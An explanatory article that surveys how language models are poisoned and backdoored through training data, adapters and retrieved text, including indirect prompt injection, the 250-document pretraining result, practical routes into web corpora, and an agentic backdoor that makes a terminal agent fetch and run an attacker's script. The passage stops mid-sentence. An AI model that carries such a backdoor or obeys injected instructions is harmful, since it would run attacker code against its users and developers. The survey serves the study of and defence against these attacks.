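# Data poisoning and backdoors carried into language models by training data, shared weights and retrieved text

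## How outside material enters a language model, and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning is an attempt to change how a machine-learning model behaves by altering material it will learn from or read. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give attackers more opportunities because their developers use so much material made by other people: web pages, example conversations, weight files from public sites, and documents that a search tool fetches when a user asks a question.

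A language model is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed procedure that turns a piece of text, the prompt, into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). An outsider who wants different output has to change the weights or the prompt. The weights change when a developer trains the model on examples or when somebody adds other numbers to them. Software changes the prompt when it puts retrieved text next to the user's question. The outside material that brings in the manipulation, called the carrier, can therefore be training data, a weight update or a retrieved passage. The model that takes it in is called the receiving model. Vassilev and colleagues list the corresponding attacker capabilities as control over training data, the model itself and the resources it takes in while running.

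### Training on examples

Suppose a developer has a set of examples, each with a context $x$ and a desired continuation $y$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the usual aim of fine-tuning as

$$\max_{\Phi}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the continuation. The training software takes an example and reads off the probability that the current weights give to each desired token. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise those probabilities fastest, takes a small step that way, and goes on to the next examples.

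The calculation does not depend on whether $y$ is true or who wrote it. A false answer may even change the weights more than a correct one, because the gradient tends to be larger when the model had given the desired token a low probability.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, trains a model to predict the next token in raw text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, which is too much text for people to read before training on it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and put new text there. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, uses much less data, but much of that also comes from outside. In distillation, a student model trains on continuations generated by another model,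 the teacher.

The poison count is the number of poisoned items, and the poison rate is their share of the whole dataset. In a very large corpus even a high count is a tiny rate, so the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on which of the two the attacker has to reach. In a pretraining corpus, 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant hidden behaviour.

### Adding to the weights

The whole effect of training is the difference between the new weights and the old ones. People share this difference as an ordinary file, without the data that produced it.

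For a big model the file is awkwardly large. Fine-tuning all of GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, produces a new 350 GB model for every task. The fix that Hu and colleagues proposed, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns only a change to it, which it stores as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Take $d = k = 12{,}288$, the width of GPT-3's layers, and $r = 4$. The full matrix has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in this way and shrank the file for one task, called an adapter, from 350 GB to 35 MB. $B$ starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until it is trained, and everything it does after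 that comes from the examples its maker chose.

Weight changes from more than one contributor can also be added together. In federated learning, participants keep their training data to themselves and send only model updates, which are combined into a shared model. Model merging combines the weight changes of several finished models by arithmetic, without further training.

Adapters are convenient, but they are harder to inspect than training data. Someone could in principle read poisoned text, whereas an adapter is a table of decimals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that an attacker who distributes adapters doesn't need to control the victim's training process and can just post the file on a sharing platform and wait for downloads. However, a user who knows which adapter is bad can subtract $BA$ to recover $W_0$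 exactly, while no comparable subtraction exists for one bad web page among the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a model.

### Reading at the moment of answering

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up passages that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, without changing the model's weights. The method takes its name from the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), and current systems still use recognisably similar steps.

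They cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. An encoder turned each piece $z$ into an embedding $\mathbf{d}(z)$, a list of numbers, which they computed in advance and stored in an index. When a question $x$ arrived, a second encoder produced an embedding $\mathbf{q}(x)$ for it. The retriever then scored passages by the inner product of the two lists,

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

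and kept the $k$ highest, with $k$ set to 5 or 10 in training. Finally the generator, the model that writes the answer, received the question and a retrieved passage joined into one text, and the system combined the resulting probabilities across passages. Present-day systems usually put all the chosen passages into one prompt. Many also add a reranker between retrieval and generation, a second model that reorders the candidates; Lewis and colleagues did well without one.

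An attacker on this route has two hurdles. The planted passage must score high enough to reach the top $k$, and it must then sway the generator. A passage that the retriever never selects is harmless. But the arithmetic after selection is lopsided. One passage in 21 million is a vanishing share of the corpus, and one in five is a large share of what the generator reads. Timing also favours the attacker, since the selling point of RAG is that an operator can update the system's knowledge by changing the index, with no retraining. A planted passage works as soon as the index includes it. (It also stops working when someone deletes it.)

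The general worry is that the attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt," as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

### False content and injected orders

A planted passage can affect a model through false content or through instructions. For example, an assistant might answer questions about a company's products from a folder of documents. If someone adds a page with the wrong warranty period and the assistant repeats it, this is poisoning with false content. The system worked as its designers intended, but it used bad material. If the added page instead contains an instruction for the model to drop the user's question and do something else, and the model follows it, this is prompt injection.

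Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in fetched text and the user never sees or types it. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, among other systems, and found that instructions on a web page could steer the model even when they were invisible to a human reader. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text.

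The difference matters most for defence. A filter can look for text that is out of place, such as an order in the middle of an encyclopedia entry, but it would miss a false date in a well-written paragraph. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), whose passages mislead with false content, draws the same contrast and cites earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms.

Researchers do not agree on what "poisoning" covers. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attacks on training and discuss false passages in a knowledge base under indirect prompt injection, although such passages need not contain instructions. Xu and colleagues separate poisoned knowledge from the exploitation of retrieved context, which is clearer, but they still place some attacks under both headings because the planted passages carry commands. The wide sense of poisoning, which covers whatever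 a model learns from or reads, is more useful for comparing carriers.

### Backdoors

Early poisoning attacks aimed to make a model perform worse. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes of data points. Their method took a mislabelled point and moved it step by step, following the gradient, to where it did the most damage to the trained classifier. When the classifier was trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, adding one crafted image raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Anyone who measures accuracy will notice an increase that large.

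Five years later, in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) removed that drawback by training image classifiers that worked normally unless a chosen mark appeared in the picture. In one digit experiment the mark was a single bright pixel in a corner, and the network was trained to read one digit as another whenever that pixel was present. Across all 90 pairings of digits, at most 0.09% of marked images did not receive the attacker's label, while the error on ordinary images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. Three road-sign networks, each trained with a different sticker as the mark, classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, one network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

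A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, in a model that otherwise acts normally. The trigger is the input pattern, such as a pixel or a sticker, and the payload is the behaviour the attacker wants it to cause, such as misidentifying a sign.

For a language model, the pattern can be a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model is trained to answer questions such as the capital of Peru, and to give the correct answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, a short fixed phrase comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model corrects mistaken users unless their question opens with the phrase. Li and colleagues also count topics, long templates, a switch of language and numerical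 embeddings as triggers, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a condition rather than a string.

The attacker wants two things at once, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses them as a single loss to minimise. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\, y^{*})\,\big]$$

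Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\tau(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger inserted, $y$ is the normal answer and $y^{*}$ is the payload. The first term penalises departures from the normal answer on ordinary inputs. The second penalises failure to produce the payload when the trigger is present, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. An attacker who controls only some of the data cannot add this formula to the training code, but does not need to, because ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples minimises much the same sum, with the poison rate in the role of $\lambda$.

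The formula also shows why benchmarks miss backdoors. A benchmark is a set of ordinary questions, so it measures only the first term, which the attacker minimises too. An honest developer and a competent attacker would therefore both produce models that score well. Gu and colleagues likewise concluded from their digit experiments that testing on a clean validation set cannot detect the attack.

Testers are also unlikely to find a trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 32 years to try at a thousand per second. This assumes the tester knows the trigger is three words long and would recognise the payload. Reading the training data may help, but attackers can make this harder too. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a clean-label attack as one in which every poisoned example keeps its original, correct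 label. A reviewer therefore can't find these examples by looking for wrong labels.

### The numbers that studies report

Two measures describe an attack and two more describe a detector. The counts below are invented, to show how each one works.

| What the tester counts | Count | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts that produce the payload | 190 of 200 | Attack success rate: 95% |
| Untriggered prompts with a correct answer | 880 of 1,000 | Clean accuracy: 88% |
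| Clean documents that a detector flags | 20 of 1,000 | False-positive rate: 2% |
| Pairs of one poisoned and one clean document in which the poisoned one gets the higher suspicion score | 97,000 of 100,000 | AUROC: 0.97 |

Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together, because a model that gives the payload to everyone has a perfect attack success rate but would quickly be discovered. Clean accuracy also has to be compared with accuracy before the attack. A score of 88% is reassuring if the unpoisoned model also scored 88%, but alarming if it scored 95%.

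Studies define a successful attack differently. In the capital-cities example, the attack succeeds when the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which the payload is compliance with harmful requests, and any answer other than a refusal counts as a success. Two attacks with reported success rates of 95% may therefore have done very different things. It also helps to test an unpoisoned model on the same trigger, because some inputs cause errors even without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues ran this control when they retrained a backdoored classifier of American road signs on Swedish ones. The backdoored network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs carrying the trigger. An unpoisoned network's accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the backdoor caused most, though perhaps not all, of the 13-point drop in the first network.

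Detectors usually give each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean items. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

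Neither AUROC nor the false-positive rate reflects how rare the poison is, and that rarity can decide whether a detector is useful on training data. Suppose the detector in the table catches 90% of poisoned documents at its 2% false-positive rate, and it scans a million documents, 250 of them poisoned. It flags 225 poisoned documents and 19,995 clean ones. About one in 90 flagged documents is poisoned, and 25 poisoned documents stay in the corpus.

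## 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 0.1% in experiments published in 2024. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on so much text. A 13-billion-parameter model might be trained on 260 billion tokens. To poison 0.1% of that, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

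Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a particular share of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

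The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary-looking text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but a tester can measure it at any point in pretraining. Compliance with harmful requests would not work as a test during pretraining, because a model without safety training tends to comply even without the trigger.

To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

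The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The share is that total divided by the number of tokens in each model's training data. The values in the last column are approximate and come from charts in a summary by Anthropic.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
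|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model was affected least, even though its poison rate was more than 20 times that of the largest. If clean text diluted the poison, the smallest model should have been affected most. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

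Larger models learn more from each example, which may have happened to cancel the dilution. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the runs with half and double the data kept the model size fixed, and the gibberish still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. The smallest attack, with 100 documents, may have failed because it ran out too early. In Anthropic's charts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the effect rose sharply after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

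### What changes the number

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with a different payload, which was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. On standard benchmarks, the backdoored model they tested scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

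The attack did, however, need more poisoned samples when they sat close together in the training data. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, however many poisoned samples contribute to each step. Training software averages the gradients of a whole batch, 1,024 samples in these runs, and then takes a single step. If half of a batch is poisoned, 512 poisoned samples produce one step. At a density of 10%, the same number of poisoned samples is spread over five batches and produces five steps, each calculated from weights that the previous step has already changed.

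They left this for further work, but it would rarely matter in a real attack. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens would nearly all land in different batches, so the number of poisoned documents would be almost the same as the number of training steps that include one.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned samples into anything from 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, with little effect on success. A formula they fitted to these runs, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the poison count, gives an idea of how little:

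$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 samples requires only three or four more poisoned samples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the formula is best treated as a summary of these runs.

The researchers got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through the company's public interface. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples raised the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. But the number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned samples were enough to pass 80%, while the lowest required 90. The number is therefore "near-constant"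 as the dataset grows only if the training recipe stays fixed, so 250 should not be treated as a safety threshold.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor. In one test, Souly and colleagues planted it near the end of pretraining, then finished the original schedule on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident. The speed of the decline also depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, but the researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

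Clean data weakened the backdoor more in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned samples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, Llama's backdoor almost disappeared. The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test was easy for the defender because the corrective examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not know. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers the harder case, in which models of different sizes go through several stages of post-training.

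### Getting text into the corpus

Souly and colleagues added their documents directly to the training data, which an outsider can't do. Anthropic considers getting documents into that data the attacker's main limitation, and notes in its summary that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed look at the problem. The researchers examined ten datasets that are lists of web addresses, mostly of captioned images, and found expired domains in all of them. For $60 a year, someone could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million. The researchers bought a few domains from each list, served no images, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a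 simulated attack on a local copy, altering just 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases.

Their other route was Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets come from periodic snapshots, which keep whatever each page contained when the software copied it. The copying followed a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before anyone reverted it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, leaving aside bans and limits on editing.

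They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains for this attack, and found none. After they warned the publishers, six datasets began to include cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. Hashes stop the attack but also cause harmlessly altered images to be rejected. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

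Both routes depend on sources that the attacker knows in advance. Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, and Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked what would happen to poison posted as comments on ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

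$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and detected comments on 3.4%. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones of about 37 words, then extracted the plain text. The poisoned comment survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. Dolma 3's filters then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

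Dividing 250 by this probability gives roughly 186,000 pages. The table follows them through each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 186,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,320 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,550 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| The page passes language filters for English | 40.4% | 530 |
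| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The headline number is misleading in one respect, because an attacker can see whether a page has comments and skip the ones that don't. That leaves about 6,300 comments to post, which a program could do easily. Finding suitable pages may be harder. In a separate and apparently larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, so their estimate also leaves out spam protection and moderators.

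The filters passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The poison therefore had little effect on whether a page passed, and the pipeline would have discarded most of the rejected poisoned pages anyway.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that advertising, which lets anyone pay to put text on thousands of sites, was not a workable route into Common Crawl. They checked more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements. The archive stores pages before their scripts run, and at that stage 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but the text that the researchers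 inspected consisted of automatic topic links and stray bits of code, none of it from an advertiser.

Comments face a further obstacle when developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters like those used in gibberish attacks survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but their accompanying trigger survived in only 6.7%. Plain false claims that one company was better than a rival survived in 65.3%.

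The 250-document attack is therefore poorly suited to the comment route. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted were long and full of random tokens, which rewriting would mostly remove. The comments that survive are short, at roughly 50 tokens each, so 250 of them total about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment.

Graf and colleagues instead tested whether fluent claims can shift a model's preferences. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with comments that favoured, for example, Boeing over Airbus, and checked which company the model ranked higher in new sentences. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the largest model ranked the favoured company higher 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference shrank to 2.3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish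 from noise with 20 test items per pair of companies.

Even that lowest rate requires many poisoned comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 surviving comments. By the estimate above, an attacker would have to post on about 260,000 pages for that many to survive.

### Public campaigns

Some people are openly trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect flawed material. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the material is computer code with logic errors and that the project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how many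 sites would join and how easily companies could filter the material out.

The result about 250 documents says little for such a campaign's chances, because it concerns behaviour tied to a rare trigger. Making a model worse in general is a different problem, and there the poison rate does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with varying amounts of poison and measured perplexity on clean text. With $\varepsilon$ for the poison rate, the relative increase over an unpoisoned model roughly followed a power law:

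$$\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Simple theory predicts an exponent $a$ of 2. Poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so halving the rate should cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to directions in which the loss is almost flat, where a little poison can move the weights a long way. They tested higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies use, and they caution that the law may not hold at very small rates. Still, the damage grew with the rate throughout the range they tested, so a saboteur who wants to make a model generally worse has to add poison in proportion to the size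 of the corpus.

A Reddit group tries to poison AI systems with false news rather than broken code. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that the group had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to the group, which had been spreading the story about Vance, and partly to the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources. The campaign affected what people read, but a search tool can retrieve a false post while answering a query, so the error isn't evidence that the group has changed any model's weights.

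## A backdoor planted in pretraining that reaches a command-line agent

The gibberish backdoor only corrupted the model's text, which a reader could ignore. An agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output, for example by running the commands it writes in a terminal. A backdoor in an agent can therefore do damage before anyone reads the output. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is the first study to plant such a backdoor through pretraining data alone.

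The payload was a command that downloads a script from an address the attacker controls and runs it at once. The model has to learn only one fixed command, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even after the developer has released the agent. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, assumed an attacker who could add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and could do nothing else. Such an attacker would not know what training follows pretraining, or which chat template the developer would use. (A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's.)

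### Showing the behaviour or stating it as fact

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two kinds of poison, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The researchers wrapped each conversation in one of 32 public chat templates, leaving out the template their own agent would later use. A declaration is an ordinary-looking technical document, such as a forum answer, a manual page or a note on a software change, that presents the link between the trigger and the command as a fact.

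To keep the model from tying the rule to one kind of text, the researchers listed 500 topics in each of 20 fields of computing and combined the topics with 20 styles of demonstration or 50 styles of declaration. The declarations came to 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each.

The paper also compares two triggers. One is a short run of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other is any file path that contains the name of a chosen company, in this case Anthropic. Computers at that company may well have such paths already, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

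### Building and testing the agent

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They then post-trained every model on clean data in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, a little under half of them about terminal commands. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers and made the safer answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempted 200 terminal tasks, and the software rewarded correct solutions.

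For each trigger, the researchers had the agent answer about 1,000 new requests 32 times each. They searched the answers for the attacker's command instead of running it, but an AI judge rated well over 90% of the commands it checked as ones that would have worked in a terminal. The table gives averages over three random seeds for models trained on declarations, after all three stages.

| Parameters | File path: success in at least one of 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: success in at least one of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
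|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 32-attempt figure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. For a single request, the other columns show that the largest model produced the command about half the time with the file path and about one time in 56 with the rare string.

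Some requests trigger the backdoor far more readily than others. One of the 1.7-billion-parameter models produced the command in 25.7% of single attempts. If every request had that same chance, 32 attempts would almost always include a success, but no model of that size succeeded on more than 83.5% of requests within 32 attempts. The lowest of the three training seeds reached only 24.4%, so randomness in training also matters a great deal.

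Part of the gap between the file path's 92.7% and the rare string's 10.5% may come from the different requests used to test them. The path appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. For the rare string, the researchers used tasks such as searching files and logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything.

Models trained without poison never produced the command, whether or not the trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the requests used to test it, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. They report no equivalent control for the file path. Testing setup requests with another company's path would show how much the model was responding to the company name and how much to setup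 requests in general.

General benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

### Why clean fine-tuning brings the backdoor out

The backdoor was usually hard to see in the freshly pretrained models. When given the file path, the 1.7-billion-parameter models produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 2.9% of requests before supervised fine-tuning and 55.9% after. The fine-tuning data contained no poison, so the models can't have learned the command from it.

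The pretrained models scored about zero on terminal tasks because they had learned to continue documents, but not yet to answer a user's request with a command. Fine-tuning taught them to answer that way, and the command from their pretraining data became one of their possible answers. The later stages changed little. In the largest models, success with the file path was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

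One 4-billion-parameter model was a large exception, succeeding on 85.0% of requests before any fine-tuning, while the average for its size was 30.2%. Fine-tuning is therefore not strictly necessary, but a developer who tested only the pretrained model would usually underestimate the danger.

### A belief or a habit

Demonstrations worked much less well than declarations. In the largest models, they led to a final success rate of 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string, even with 32 attempts. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of response, which clean conversations easily overwrite. Declarations may instead teach a belief about how to respond to the trigger, which clean training does nothing to correct.

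The results fit this account but don't really test it. If clean training had overwritten a habit, the habit should have been visible before that training, but models trained on demonstrations averaged at most 0.3% success after pretraining. In the largest models with the file path, success rose to 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Perhaps the models had learned the habit only within the 32 chat templates used in the poison. Testing them in those templates before and after fine-tuning could show whether clean training erased the habit or the habit never carried over to a new template.

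The two kinds of poison also differed in variety. The declarations used fifty styles, which gave 500,000 combinations of topic and style, while the demonstrations had 200,000 combinations. A fairer comparison would have used the same number for both.

The researchers showed that the models had learned more than a list of file paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest models trained on declarations succeeded on 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poison. This is good evidence that the models generalised, though a habit might generalise in the same way.

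### Far fewer documents

Half a million documents is 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. To see how few would suffice, the researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each of several smaller amounts, using the rare string as the trigger. With 50,000 documents, the final success rate over 32 attempts was 0.8%. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, it was 1.4% over 32 attempts and 0.07% for a single attempt. Without the trigger, the same requests never produced the command.

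A smaller dose probably does not work better than a larger one. The difference is only about six requests in 1,000, while three seeds with identical settings at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The run at 0.0005% shows that a backdoor can survive at that rate, but a single seed is weak evidence of how often one would. Five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, ended at 0%.

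### Backdoors planted after pretraining

The best-known earlier evidence that backdoors can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code normally but vulnerable code when a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a range of safety training methods failed to remove such behaviour. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning the models directly, which someone who can only post text on the web cannot do.

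Clean training can weaken a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three finished coding models, so that a trigger in a code comment made the agent try to send a file of credentials to an attacker. At first the attack succeeded on every test input. After 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded on 8% of inputs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion and 7% for the 30-billion. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then barely changed these rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8% respectively.

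Supervised fine-tuning thus weakened these backdoors, whereas it had brought out the one planted in pretraining. The likely reason is that the finished models could already write commands and produced the payload every time beforehand, so fine-tuning had no hidden ability to bring out.

Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of a single clean training step with an approximation:

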